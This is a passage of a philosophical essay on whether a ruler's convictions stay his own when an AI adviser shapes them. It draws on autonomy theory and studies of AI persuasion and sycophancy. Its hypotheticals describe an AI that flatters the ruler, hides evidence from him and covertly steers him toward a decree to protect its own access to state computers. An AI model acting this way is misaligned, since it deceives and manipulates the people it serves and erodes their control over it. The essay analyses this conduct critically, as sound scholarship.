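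Knutzen also argues that, since most people accept that ignorance of facts can undermine autonomy, it looks arbitrary to deny that blindness to values can. An AI could hide the number of people who died in the prisons, or it could gradually dull the ruler's sense that their deaths matter. It would be strange if only hiding the number affected his ability to govern himself.

### Better judgement without noticing

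If autonomy is the ability to respond to reasons, then anything that strengthens that ability makes a person more autonomous. Knutzen (2020) accepts this general picture in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, putting the capacity to track what matters ahead of authenticity. Suppose the AI notices that the ruler skims every report from the poorer districts. Without telling him, it moves those reports to the morning, when he reads carefully. Within a year he understands the districts much better. On this account he has become more autonomous, although he neither asked for the change nor knows about it.

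The result is easy to accept when put that way. If a ruler's cook stops serving coffee after dinner, the ruler may also sleep and judge better, and nobody would conclude that the cook now runs the government. The result is harder to accept if an AI secretly re-educates JoJo until he can see that torture is wrong. He is then sane by Wolf's condition and may be responsible for the first time in his life, but Fischer and Ravizza would still ask whether the reformed reasoning is his own.

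Improving someone's judgement is also different from supplying him with correct conclusions. If the AI only made JoJo recoil from torture, it would improve his reaction but not his judgement. One test is to give him a problem the AI had not prepared him for, such as whether to punish a village that hid a deserter. His judgement has improved if he sees for himself what the villagers have at stake. If he has to wait for the AI's view, the AI has only given him some good answers, which it could later withdraw.

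### Reasons and what looks like reasons

Graff writes about social media, where algorithms choose what each user sees to maximise clicks and time on the site. The algorithms are trained to use whatever works, whether or not it gives users a reason for anything. Graff therefore looks for the harm in the influence itself and does not have to show that anybody intended it. An influence can weaken a person's ability to recognise reasons, or leave that ability intact but present things easily mistaken for reasons, such as false news. Graff gives examples of these risks but does not claim to have measured them.

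Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured something close to the second risk. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about one of 707 political issues, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9.1. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

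The researchers also varied how the models argued. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence shifted listeners' views by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between the conditions.

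Evidence moved people more than rhetoric did, which suggests that they respond to reasons, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that 81% were accurate overall. When GPT-4o was instructed to use information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had started out opposed, and that almost 30% of the model's claims would be inaccurate.

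The falsehoods do not seem to be why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it was no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, they also found no evidence that inaccurate claims added persuasive power once they had accounted for the total number of claims.

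A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues 2026), comes closer to the philosophical question. AI systems beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, which cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to how much they thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05), and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

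Someone who responds to reasons changes his mind when the facts count against his view, but these listeners changed theirs when they heard many claims that sounded like such facts, whether or not the claims were true. The AI hadn't reached its position by weighing the evidence either, since it argued for whichever stance it was told to take.

Hackenburg and colleagues cannot say why the number of claims matters, so the listeners may have been responding to reasons. A longer list may contain more that deserves weight, or it may be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular listener. But a listener who takes the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong is not responding to reasons. Still, no one can verify 37 claims in 15 minutes, and it can be sensible to trust a source that is usually right. In Graff's terms, these listeners may have had all the competence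 they needed but been in conditions where they could not use it.

Unlike the participants, the ruler has officials who can check claims. He has also been talking with the AI for two years, but most of the effect of a single conversation wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They did not test the effect of talking to the AI every evening.

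### Coherence and missing warnings

Graff's second condition is personal coherence. A person often has good reasons to do several things, and makes his life his own by choosing among them in line with his commitments and plans. In Graff's example, Alice has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. A social media site detects that she feels insecure at night and shows her a concert advertisement, and she buys tickets. Going to a concert is reasonable, but if this happens every week, she never learns French, and the reasons she acts on in the evenings are not really her own.

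The ruler also talks to the AI late at night. If it brings up the two provinces whenever he is tired and afraid, he may hear true and serious reasons for delay each time without ever considering his old commitment to elections. He can change that commitment and remain coherent, but he has to give it up knowingly, not find one day that he has stopped acting on it.

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) describe two reasons why the ruler might not notice. One is that AI systems seldom show when they are failing. A person can see that a shovel is broken, and a radiologist can see that a patient moved during a scan. But an AI may use the same fluent prose to summarize the budget and to forecast a kind of unrest that was absent from its training data. People monitor their own thinking through feelings of doubt and ease, an ability psychologists call metacognition. Without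 warning signs, the ruler feels at ease when he ought to slow down and check.

The other reason is that values can shift unconsciously. Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and others in which people wrote about social media with a slanted AI writing assistant. Their own opinions moved towards the slant. Only 10% noticed the slant when it matched their existing views, and 30% when it did not. Buijsman and colleagues argue that a change of values can be authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it, since otherwise they cannot judge whether it fits who they are. They infer from short experiments like this one that such shifts build up over years, which is plausible, though the experiments don't show it.

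This condition also limits the earlier conclusion about unnoticed improvement. A change in the ruler's values that he could never detect would fail the condition, even if it made him a better man. The change in when his reports arrive meets the condition, because he could easily find out that they now come in the morning.

Buijsman and colleagues propose, among other remedies, that people and AI work on a problem separately. In one breast-cancer screening trial, a radiologist and an AI each examined the scans, and a warning from either was enough to send the patient for further tests. A ruler could have his officials write their own forecast for the provinces before anyone sees the AI's. If the two forecasts disagree, he has a reason to question the AI's, even though its prose gave him none.

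### What the account implies for the five rulers

After open argument, the ruler still responds to reasons on either reading of "mechanism". If the militias disarmed, the AI would report it and he would reconsider. But the persuasion experiments suggest that an honest AI that answers every doubt with forty true claims, even on both sides, may leave him counting arguments instead of weighing them, so he needs time to answer back.

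When the AI selects which evidence the ruler sees, everything it tells him is true, so checking its claims would not reveal what it left out. His own reasoning still responds to reasons, but the process that combines it with the AI's selection does not. The ruler still makes the decision, and he could change course if someone else brought him the missing reports.

Drift by flattery makes the process behind the decree respond to the ruler's first inclination and hardly at all to conditions in the provinces. If he had leaned towards holding the vote, the AI would have praised that, and he would now be just as certain of the opposite. The praise also makes him feel right whether or not he is, which damages the metacognition he would need to notice the problem.

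In covert steering, the process behind the ruler's decisions may be highly responsive to reasons, but those reasons are the AI's. If the opposition promised not to touch the AI's access to the state's computers, the AI might start nudging the ruler back towards an election, and he would find excellent grounds for holding one. His own reasoning could pass the test throughout. The combined process fails it because the decree doesn't depend on the danger of war, and because he has never taken responsibility for being steered. Asking whether a regime's decisions follow human reasons is also one way to ask whether humans control it.

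The ruler who asked the AI to remove his doubts has the best claim to own the process, because he chose it knowingly. As on Weimer's view, whether the process still responds to reasons depends on whether he can still take contrary evidence seriously. If he cannot, he might read next spring that the provinces are quiet, fully understand the report, and still feel no need to do anything about the decree.

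## Relational autonomy: the ruler's dependence and isolation

A minister who asked the ruler why the decree was still in force might make him feel he should reconsider it. Unlike the accounts discussed so far, relational accounts give such people a part in autonomy itself. Their defenders make two quite different claims.

The first claim is causal. People learn to think for themselves from parents, teachers and friends, and bad company can weaken that ability. The second is constitutive, meaning that certain relations with others are part of what autonomy is. Natalie Stoljar's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the second claim with the view that an autonomous choice requires a wide enough range of significant options. On this view, a person without those options cannot choose autonomously, however clear and independent her mind is.

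Frankfurt, Christman and Fischer could all accept the causal claim. A blunt minister might help the ruler reflect, learn where his conviction came from, or notice that the violence has stopped. The constitutive claim is more radical. Mele argued that two people with the same mind can differ in autonomy because of their pasts. If the constitutive claim is true, two rulers with the same mind and the same past can differ in autonomy because of who surrounds them now.

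### Authority, answerability and self-worth

Marina Oshana makes the most demanding constitutive claim. She holds that an autonomous person must have actual power over the choices that direct her life, within a framework of values she has set for herself, and that nobody else may have effective authority over those choices. A medieval serf, even a content one, fails this test because the lord controls the routine of his life. Oshana says that a wife who defers to her husband in everything also lacks autonomy, "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". But a newly released prisoner who longs to go back to prison can be autonomous, because nobody controls him any more.

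The dissident in the ruler's prison fails Oshana's test, though her convictions may be entirely her own. The ruler may fail it too, even though nobody can give him orders. Oshana asks who has power in practice, and an adviser can have a good deal of it without giving orders. If everything the ruler knows about the two provinces comes from the AI, the AI can largely determine what he decides about them.

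Andrea Westlund argues that an autonomous person holds herself answerable to outside critics for the commitments that guide her actions, and responds when they ask her to justify herself. Westlund imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate place in their community. One considers other people's criticisms and replies to them, even if they never convince her, while the other does not. Only the first is autonomous on this account, which does not require her to reach any particular conclusion.

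This readiness is a state of the woman's own mind, but the account is still constitutively relational. In a reply to critics, Westlund explains that an autonomous person holds herself to a demand, and that a demand is something one party makes of another. Even when she is alone, she regards herself as someone whom others may ask for reasons.

Paul Benson adds that autonomy requires a sense of self-worth. He describes an excitable, passionate woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her temperament as a mental illness. She trusts him and the science he appeals to, so she comes to believe that she is unstable and incompetent. She can still reason well, but Benson thinks she has lost autonomy because she no longer considers herself competent to answer for what she does in light of the demands she thinks others might properly make of her.

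Catriona Mackenzie suggests that these philosophers describe different dimensions of autonomy. Self-determination, which Oshana describes, means having the opportunities to make important decisions and carry them out. Self-governance means having the skills and capacities to do so. Self-authorisation, which Westlund and Benson emphasise, means regarding oneself as entitled to decide and to speak for oneself. Mackenzie holds that people can sustain this attitude only if others recognise them. Stoljar points out that Mackenzie's scheme leaves open whether someone who does well on one dimension and badly on another is autonomous.

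### A man nobody contradicts

Philosophers developed these accounts largely to explain what oppression does to people, and many of their examples are women with little power at home or in society. The ruler has more power than anyone else in his country, but that power can isolate him. Benson's excitable woman suffers because her husband will not take her seriously, whereas the ruler's ministers may defer to him so much that they stop arguing with him. If he dismisses the few who still argue and closes the newspapers that criticise him, the AI may be the only adviser left with anything to tell him.

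On Oshana's account, this can count as a loss of autonomy, because the ruler's information, and with it much of his practical power, now depends on one source that he cannot check. Benson's condition gives the opposite result. The ruler has no doubt that he is fit to decide, and an AI that praises his judgement will make him surer. He may also think that only history is entitled to judge him. Benson counts only the demands that a person considers appropriate, so the ruler can then feel fully competent to answer for himself without giving his citizens any answer.

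Carolyn McLeod, another philosopher in this tradition, has a condition that fits the ruler's case better. She agrees that autonomy requires self-trust, but she holds that the trust must be justified, and it is not justified when a person overestimates his competence, as the flattered ruler does.

The ruler could also have too little self-trust, even with an honest adviser. Suppose the AI's forecasts have been better than his for two years, and he has gradually stopped believing that his own opinion on anything is worth having. He would then resemble Benson's excitable woman, except that nobody has insulted or deceived him.

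On Westlund's account, an isolated ruler keeps his autonomy if he would still listen to a critic who got into his office, even if no critic ever does. But his readiness to listen may fade if he never uses it. He may also appear to answer critics while having the AI draft his replies, as it drafts his speeches. Stoljar says that if very deferential people answer for themselves at all, the reasons of those they defer to will govern their answers. A ruler who reads out the AI's defence of the decree without considering the objection has not answered his critics in Westlund's sense.

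In Mackenzie's scheme, the isolated ruler scores very high on self-authorisation and has almost unlimited opportunities to carry out his decisions. He is weak in self-governance, because he has lost the people with whom he would exercise and correct his judgement. Oshana would presumably also question his self-determination, since he does not control what he bases his decisions on.

### Can the AI be the other party?

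Although the ruler is isolated, he talks to the AI every night, and in the open argument case it presents him with strong objections. Whether these conversations make up for the missing ministers depends on what kind of relation he can have with an AI.

Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, argue that other people's respect is one of several things that make up a person's autonomy. They doubt that AI can supply it, because only moral agents can have duties or respect anybody. Experts disagree about whether machines could ever be moral agents, but Laitinen and Sahlgren say that none seem to be now.

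They apply "ought-to-be" norms to AI, so they do not treat everything it does to people as morally neutral. A clock has no duty to show the time, but it ought to be something people can read the time from, and it is defective if it isn't. Similarly, an AI adviser ought to be one that does not manipulate its user. They work out what the AI ought to be like by asking what duties a moral agent would have in its place. Designers, sellers, users and legislators have the duty to make it that way.

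One such norm concerns cognitive heteronomy, their term for willingly deferring to someone else instead of forming one's own judgement. They say an AI should support its users' autonomy and discourage this deference. So an adviser that always answers "What should I do?" with a decision may be defective by this standard, even if the decisions are good.

If they are right about respect, the AI cannot give the ruler the recognition that Mackenzie thinks self-authorisation needs. Westlund's account leaves it a larger role. The AI can state a provincial voter's objection as well as she could, and the ruler can practise his readiness to answer by replying. But the voter, unlike the AI, is demanding a justification for something the ruler did to her. Even if the AI passes on her demand or imagines it, he still owes the answer to her.

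An AI can take away a person's autonomy without being a moral agent. Joseph Raz, whom Stoljar cites, imagines a woman on a desert island whom a wild animal hunts day and night. She has so few real options that she cannot be autonomous, though the animal neither respects nor disrespects her. An AI that controls everything the ruler reads could likewise deprive him of the power that Oshana says autonomy requires. On these accounts, an AI can destroy the relations that autonomy needs more easily than it can replace them.

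### What flattery does to relations with others

The causal claim can be tested. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how a flattering AI affects people's dealings with each other. They first measured how often 11 AI models approved of what users had done or planned to do, and found that the models did so 49% more often than humans. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

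Three experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either approved of their conduct or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with an AI for eight turns. According to the study's 2025 preprint, the researchers had instructed one version of the AI to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

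People who talked to the approving version then rated themselves about one point (25%) more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about 10% less willing to repair the relationship by apologising, making amends or changing their own behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, where people felt 62% and 43% more in the right and were 28% and 21% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the approving one.

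Participants nevertheless preferred the approving AI. In the live conversations, they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted its competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Many described it as objective or fair. In one experiment, participants who believed a human had written the reply trusted it more than those who believed an AI had, but the flattery affected both groups' judgements about equally.

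Cheng and colleagues also found that the approving replies contained fewer mentions of the other person in the quarrel and less consideration of their point of view. This may explain part of the effect. It matters particularly for Westlund's account, because a ruler whose adviser rarely mentions the opposition's reasons gets little practice in answering them.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. They also measured intentions after a single exchange. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) instead compared choices made without help with choices made after talking to an AI. Its 1,500 participants each faced ten of 30 decision problems, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger, and said which way they were leaning before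 they chose or talked to the AI.

The ordinary version of the AI was flattering, and gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no AI. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the AI would drive people further apart. A version told to flatter more removed most of the benefit, but people still did not end up significantly further apart than those who had no AI.

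Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn from the AI's information and allow for the flattery they expect. The convergence was smaller among people who used AI less often, who may be less aware of the flattery. The two studies are compatible, because flattering advice can be worse than critical advice and still be better than no advice. A mildly flattering AI may therefore be better for the isolated ruler than no adviser. But he has nobody to compare it with, so he may find it hard to judge how much to discount its advice.

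The evidence on politics is also mixed. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). They concluded that people's liking for flattering AI, and their failure to notice the flattery, may create "echo chambers" (quoted in PsyPost, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*). Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models did not affect political attitudes in this research, and that the shifts came from models made explicitly more or less flattering.

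Contradiction can help even when it comes from a machine. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) reports an experiment with 83 people in which a chatbot that consistently opposed people's arguments shifted their opinions more than one that reinforced them. But those who had talked to the reinforcing chatbot were more agreeable in later discussions with other people. Flattery may therefore make a ruler more confident without making him ruder to his critics.

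### The same five cases, with and without ministers

The ruler could end up with the same wholehearted conviction in two different settings. In the first, his ministers have their own sources of intelligence, newspapers print what they like, and people can contradict him without losing their jobs. In the second, the ministers read only the AI's summaries, the newspapers have closed, and nobody else gets into his office.

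When the AI selects the ruler's evidence, having other people around makes an obvious difference, because a minister can bring him the missing reports. If he reads them and still favours the decree, there is much less reason to deny that the conviction is his. The causal claim is enough to explain this change, because the minister has altered what the ruler knows.

Independent ministers should also help against drift by flattery, since the ruler can compare the AI's praise with what they tell him. But participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments put more trust in an adviser that agreed with them than in one that didn't. If the ruler does the same, he will consult the AI more and his ministers less, and may end up alone without anyone having planned it.

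Covert steering is harder when ministers are watching, because the AI has to choose steps they will not question. If it succeeds anyway, their presence does not make the conviction the ruler's own. Westlund's account has trouble with covert steering whether or not ministers are present, because the steered ruler may answer every critic patiently and sincerely, and change his mind when they make a good point that the AI has not prepared him for. Stoljar argues in *Answerability* (2018) that answerability may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy, and covert steering supports that view.

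Ministers help only if the ruler can still take contrary evidence seriously. If he can't, he may hear them out politely, but he isn't ready to answer them in Westlund's sense.

Open argument is the most revealing case. With ministers around him, the ruler counts as autonomous on all four relational accounts, provided that he still trusts his own judgement. When he is alone with the AI, he still counts as autonomous on the endorsement, historical and reasons-responsive accounts, because he has heard the best case for voting and would reconsider if the facts changed. He also does on Westlund's account. But his position is like that of a serf who has a kind and truthful lord and is still a serf. If the AI began to deceive him next month, nobody could tell him. On this reading of Oshana's account, he lacks autonomy even though nobody has misled him.

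Oshana's account judges the whole person rather than single convictions, so it does not require the odd conclusion that the ruler's conviction about the election is not his own. He may have reached it autonomously even though, in his isolation, his future convictions depend on the AI's continued honesty. Unlike the serf, he can change his position by signing an order to reopen the newspapers, which an honest AI would presumably advise him to do.

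This distinction matters to the neighbouring government about to sign a treaty with him. It can treat today's signature as his own decision. It can be much less certain that he would notice a good reason to change course next year, and nothing in the transcripts of two years of honest conversation would settle that question.

### Monks, soldiers and chosen dependence

Under Oshana's requirement, people in some respectable ways of life seem not to count as autonomous. A monk vows to obey his abbot, and a volunteer soldier agrees to obey her officers. Both may have thought about the decision for years. If nobody under another's authority is autonomous, neither of them is, though both freely chose how they live.

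Christman's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the general objection that a theory is no longer neutral about how to live if it denies autonomy to people who freely enter a life under others' command. Such a theory counts people as autonomous only if their lives are acceptable from a particular political or theoretical point of view. Other critics think it disrespectful to tell a thoughtful woman who accepts a subordinate role that she does not govern herself.

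A defender of Oshana can reply that choosing to be ruled is different from ruling oneself. The monk took his vows autonomously, but the abbot now directs his days. This is not a criticism of the monk, because autonomy is only one good among others and he may have given up some of it for something he values more. Some philosophers also deny that merely saying a person lacks autonomy is disrespectful.

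Intuition is unlikely to settle the matter. Khader (2020) observes that feminist philosophers react in opposite ways to a woman who believes, on reflection, that wives should be submissive. Some take her to show that a traditional life can be autonomous, while others reject any theory that implies this.

The reply works well for a person's situation as a whole but badly for single convictions. The abbot decides when the monk gets up, but the monk's faith may still be as much his own as anyone's. So the objection is another reason not to rely on Oshana's account alone to decide whether the ruler's view of elections is his own.

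Even if the objection succeeds, it defends few of the ways the ruler might depend on the AI. The monk knows that he has an abbot and what he has promised him. A ruler who is covertly steered doesn't know that anything is directing him, and one whose evidence is selected by the AI doesn't know what he depends on it for. Neither has chosen his dependence. A ruler is more like the monk if he asks the AI to remove his doubts or knowingly keeps an honest AI as his only adviser, and more like him still if he freely hands over power altogether. But the monk's vow binds only the monk, while the citizens who have lost their vote never agreed to depend on the ruler's adviser.

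## Is an AI adviser different from a human tutor or minister?

The most serious objection to asking whether an AI has compromised a ruler's autonomy is probably that all convictions come from other people. On this view, an AI adviser only does what tutors, priests and ministers have always done. The citizens never chose the ruler's parents, schoolteachers or party either. His old belief in holding every election on time might have come from a history teacher he had at fifteen, who chose the textbooks, praised him when he agreed with her and hoped her pupils would grow up to be democrats. If that belief was his own, it is hard to see why the one that replaced it should not be.

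*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research from psychology, economics and sociology and concludes that people build their preferences through dealing with other people, tools and institutions. People often come to value an option more because they have chosen it. They like a medical treatment better when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. Schools and public health campaigns set out to change what people want. So the ruler never had a set of convictions free of outside influence for the AI to disturb.

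In *Freedom and Indoctrination*, Michael Garnett (2015) describes a problem for the view that manipulation takes away a person's freedom. Parents and teachers also shape what a child will later do, without the child's consent, so a theory that condemned manipulators for this would have to condemn everyone who has brought up a child.

The objection shows only that the two kinds of influence are alike, which doesn't make either of them harmless. If a minister covertly steered the ruler for two years to protect his own job, most people would think the minister had taken something from the ruler. To reassure us about the AI, the objector needs an example of a human adviser who shaped a ruler's convictions in a similar way without raising the same doubts.

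### Seneca and Nero

In AD 49 Agrippina, the wife of the emperor Claudius, brought the philosopher Seneca back from exile to teach her eleven-year-old son, the future emperor Nero. When Nero took the throne five years later, Seneca stayed on as his adviser and speechwriter. According to the historian Tacitus, older Romans remarked that Nero was the first emperor to need someone else's eloquence.

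Seneca also wrote Nero an essay, *On Clemency*, presented as a mirror in which Nero could see himself. It portrays him as merciful. Seneca recalls that when Nero had to sign an order to execute two robbers, he said he wished he had never learned to write. The ruler's AI does something similar when it describes the ruler as a man who puts lives before procedure.

Tacitus reports that Seneca and Burrus, the commander of the guard, also let Nero enjoy fairly harmless pleasures to keep him from worse ones. Seneca profited from his position, and a hostile senator publicly asked how a philosopher had made 300 million sesterces in four years at court.

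Seneca's guidance of Nero shares several features with covert steering, including small concessions, a plan that Nero had not made and an adviser who gained from it. But Seneca addressed his essay to Nero openly, and Nero could have read and approved its main purpose. Seneca's guidance also differs from drift by flattery, because he praised Nero for the mercy he hoped Nero would show, whereas an AI trained to please praises a ruler for whatever the ruler already favours.

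Burrus died in 62 and Seneca lost his influence. Tacitus writes that Tigellinus, one of the new commanders of the guard, then tried to find out whom Nero feared most and persuaded him to have two noblemen killed. Three years later Nero forced Seneca to kill himself.

Tacitus wrote about fifty years after Nero's death and disliked him, so his account of the advisers' motives may be partly guesswork. But even if the account is accurate, it doesn't reassure us about AI. Historians have often credited Seneca and Burrus with the mild early years of the reign, which implies doubt that the mildness was Nero's own. People have therefore long asked whether a ruler's convictions are his own when an adviser helped form them, but nobody has answered in a way that makes such influence look innocent.

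### From remote control to an ordinary childhood

The philosopher Derk Pereboom also argues that manipulation and upbringing are alike, but he uses the likeness to argue against compatibilism, the view that people can be morally responsible even if determinism is true. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, summarises Pereboom's four cases. In each, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons.

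1. Neuroscientists created Plum and control him by something like radio. They produce every state of his mind, moment by moment, as he reasons his way to the killing.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they cannot control him directly.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason in this way when he was too young to prevent it.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a world where determinism is true.

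In all four cases Plum acts in character and identifies with the desires that move him. He responds to reasons in a stable, sane pattern and can regulate his behaviour by moral reasons. He therefore meets Frankfurt's condition as well as Fischer and Ravizza's. Pereboom argues that no difference between one case and the next could affect responsibility. He concludes that since Plum is not responsible when scientists control him by radio, Plum is not responsible after a normal upbringing either, and that if determinism is true, neither is anyone else.

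The objector and Pereboom agree that upbringing resembles manipulation. The objector argues that since upbringing doesn't undermine a person's autonomy, the AI's influence doesn't either. Pereboom argues that people manipulated by neuroscientists aren't responsible for what they do, and concludes that nobody with an ordinary childhood is responsible either. The resemblance alone doesn't show which of them is right.

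Mele's zygote argument involves no interference with a living person. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of her deterministic universe and its exact state, so she can work out which zygote, or fertilised egg, will grow into a man who brings the event about. She creates that zygote in a woman's body. It grows into Ernie, who thirty years later thinks over what to do and does what Diana planned. De Marco and Cyr (2024) compare Ernie with Bernie in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*. Bernie is exactly like Ernie except that his zygote came about in the ordinary way. Many people feel that Ernie is less responsible than Bernie, but nobody ever bypassed Ernie's judgement, so Mele's conditions on a person's history cannot explain the difference.

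The problem remains even if determinism is false. In their survey of these arguments, De Marco and Cyr describe a woman whom manipulators have given a killer's values, but who until the last moment might kill one neighbour, kill his twin or faint. She still doesn't seem responsible for the murder she commits. As Garnett points out, someone who makes an action very likely has, in the ordinary sense, brought it about. The ruler's AI could therefore bring about a decision by making it very likely, without guaranteeing it.

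### Accepting the verdict or naming a difference

Philosophers who give a hard-line reply accept that a manipulated person may be responsible, while those who give a soft-line reply point to a difference between him and ordinary people. McKenna takes the hard line. He starts with the version of Pereboom's Plum who had a normal upbringing, and describes him as a man who can feel remorse, pride and gratitude. He argues that an open-minded person should be undecided about whether determinism deprives such a man of responsibility. If Pereboom is right that none of the differences between the cases matter, that person should be equally undecided about whether the Plum whom scientists control by radio is responsible.

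McKenna supports this with examples from real people's lives. One woman, Ann, grew up while a parent was slowly dying. She learned from this not to waste her life, and she regards the experience as a source of her freedom. She did not choose it, just as people do not choose to be changed by a religious conversion or the birth of a child.

Pereboom replies that an undecided person should stay open to cases that clarify the question, and that remote control is one. McKenna concedes that it counts for something, but thinks lives like Ann's should count for more. That seems right for someone trying to judge ordinary people. His view has weaker support when applied to the manipulated Plum, because nobody made Ann's parent ill in order to make Ann useful.

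McKenna's reply shows only that we should not be sure the covertly steered ruler lacks responsibility for the decree. De Marco and Cyr report that McKenna also suggested, in earlier work, that people manipulated as adults are fully responsible for what they do afterwards but are responsible for fewer things, because they did not help to form the character they act from. On this view, the ruler would be responsible for signing the decree but not for having become a man who would sign it. Someone who accepts this view of responsibility can still deny that he is autonomous, as Fischer does.

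Defenders of the soft line must find something that is present in covert steering and absent from a decent education. McKenna thinks this usually only delays defeat, because an opponent can rewrite the story so that the victim meets whatever condition the defenders propose. A reply may also cover very few cases. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) addresses only direct control, so it tells us little about a ruler who spends two years thinking and arguing.

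But McKenna's warning matters less for the ruler than for the theory of free will. A general defence of compatibilism has to survive every case philosophers can imagine, including one with an all-knowing goddess. Answering the objection from upbringing only requires finding a difference between actual teachers and the kind of AI that steers the ruler.

### Does another agent's purpose matter?

One obvious candidate for the difference is that the AI in covert steering is trying to get something from the ruler. Joseph Raz treats this kind of aim as relevant to autonomy itself. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he holds that an autonomous person needs the right mental abilities, an adequate range of options and independence. Coercion and manipulation both violate independence because they subject one person's will to another's. Coercion takes options away, while manipulation leaves them in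 place but distorts how a person makes decisions or forms preferences. The wild animal on Raz's desert island takes away the woman's options, but it cannot violate her independence in this sense.

Teachers also have purposes for their pupils, so Raz's condition needs a way to tell which purposes threaten autonomy. On Garnett's test, a person is not subject to a foreign will if he could understand that someone intends to get him to do something by certain means, and would not reject that intention if he knew of it. His acceptance does not count if it results from the same kind of subjection.

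Most people want to act on good reasons, so they accept being offered them. They may also accept influence they have requested, such as from a hypnotist hired to stop them smoking. But a religious believer who cares more about her faith than about evidence may be subject to a foreign will if someone forces her to listen to atheist arguments, however good they are. An AI could therefore violate a ruler's independence even by arguing openly about elections, if he had ordered it not to discuss them.

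Garnett thinks subjection increases with how strongly the person would reject the other party's intention, how much the influence raises the chance that he will do what the other party wants, and how specific the desired action is. The history teacher wanted her pupils to value democracy and left them to work out what that meant. Seneca wanted a merciful emperor, which also left Nero a good deal to decide. The AI steers the ruler toward one decree, makes that decree much more likely, and has a motive the ruler would reject if he learned of it. On this account, covert steering and education differ in degree, but the difference is very large.

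Sarah Buss argues in *Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons* (2005) that manipulation usually leaves self-government intact, because a manipulator typically relies on the other person to make a choice and does not take the choice away. She also denies that autonomous people would always refuse to be manipulated, since they may welcome the charm and concealment that help people fall in love. If manipulation is wrong, the reason must often be something other than a loss of self-government.

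Buss and Westlund's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of Othello, who kills his wife because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful. He fails to do what he has good reason to do, but he is still the author of his act. In Shakespeare's play, Iago encourages this belief with hints and false evidence over several scenes, so Othello is much like a ruler whose convictions an AI helped form.

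Buss argues persuasively that the killing was Othello's own act. He made up his mind, and nobody would excuse him on the grounds that Iago had lied to him. But the entry describes the minimal self-government needed to hold a person accountable, and it allows that brainwashing can remove even that. Autonomy about a particular conviction requires more than this minimum. Watching Iago would also have been a better way to protect Desdemona than studying Othello's values.

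Gideon Yaffe, whose view De Marco and Cyr discuss, explains why a manipulator matters even when chance could have produced the same state of mind. He imagines a monarch who keeps a child in a dark room to make the child too docile to rebel, and another child confined in the same way by misfortune. The monarch's prisoner has fewer lives open to it, because the monarch will intervene if it begins to develop differently, while nothing stops the other child from doing so. Similarly, an AI that steers the ruler would notice a returning doubt and try to dispel it, while a slanted history book would not change in response.

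De Marco and Cyr raise several difficulties. A manipulator might give his victim a killer's values and then die, leaving nobody to correct her course, but she would seem no freer. Or he might go to the wrong address and transform a woman he had no plans for, but his mistake would not make her new values more her own. Suppose the AI intended only the decree, but the ruler also used his new conviction as a reason to arrest the judges who opposed it. The fact that the AI had not intended the arrests would hardly make them more autonomous than the decree.

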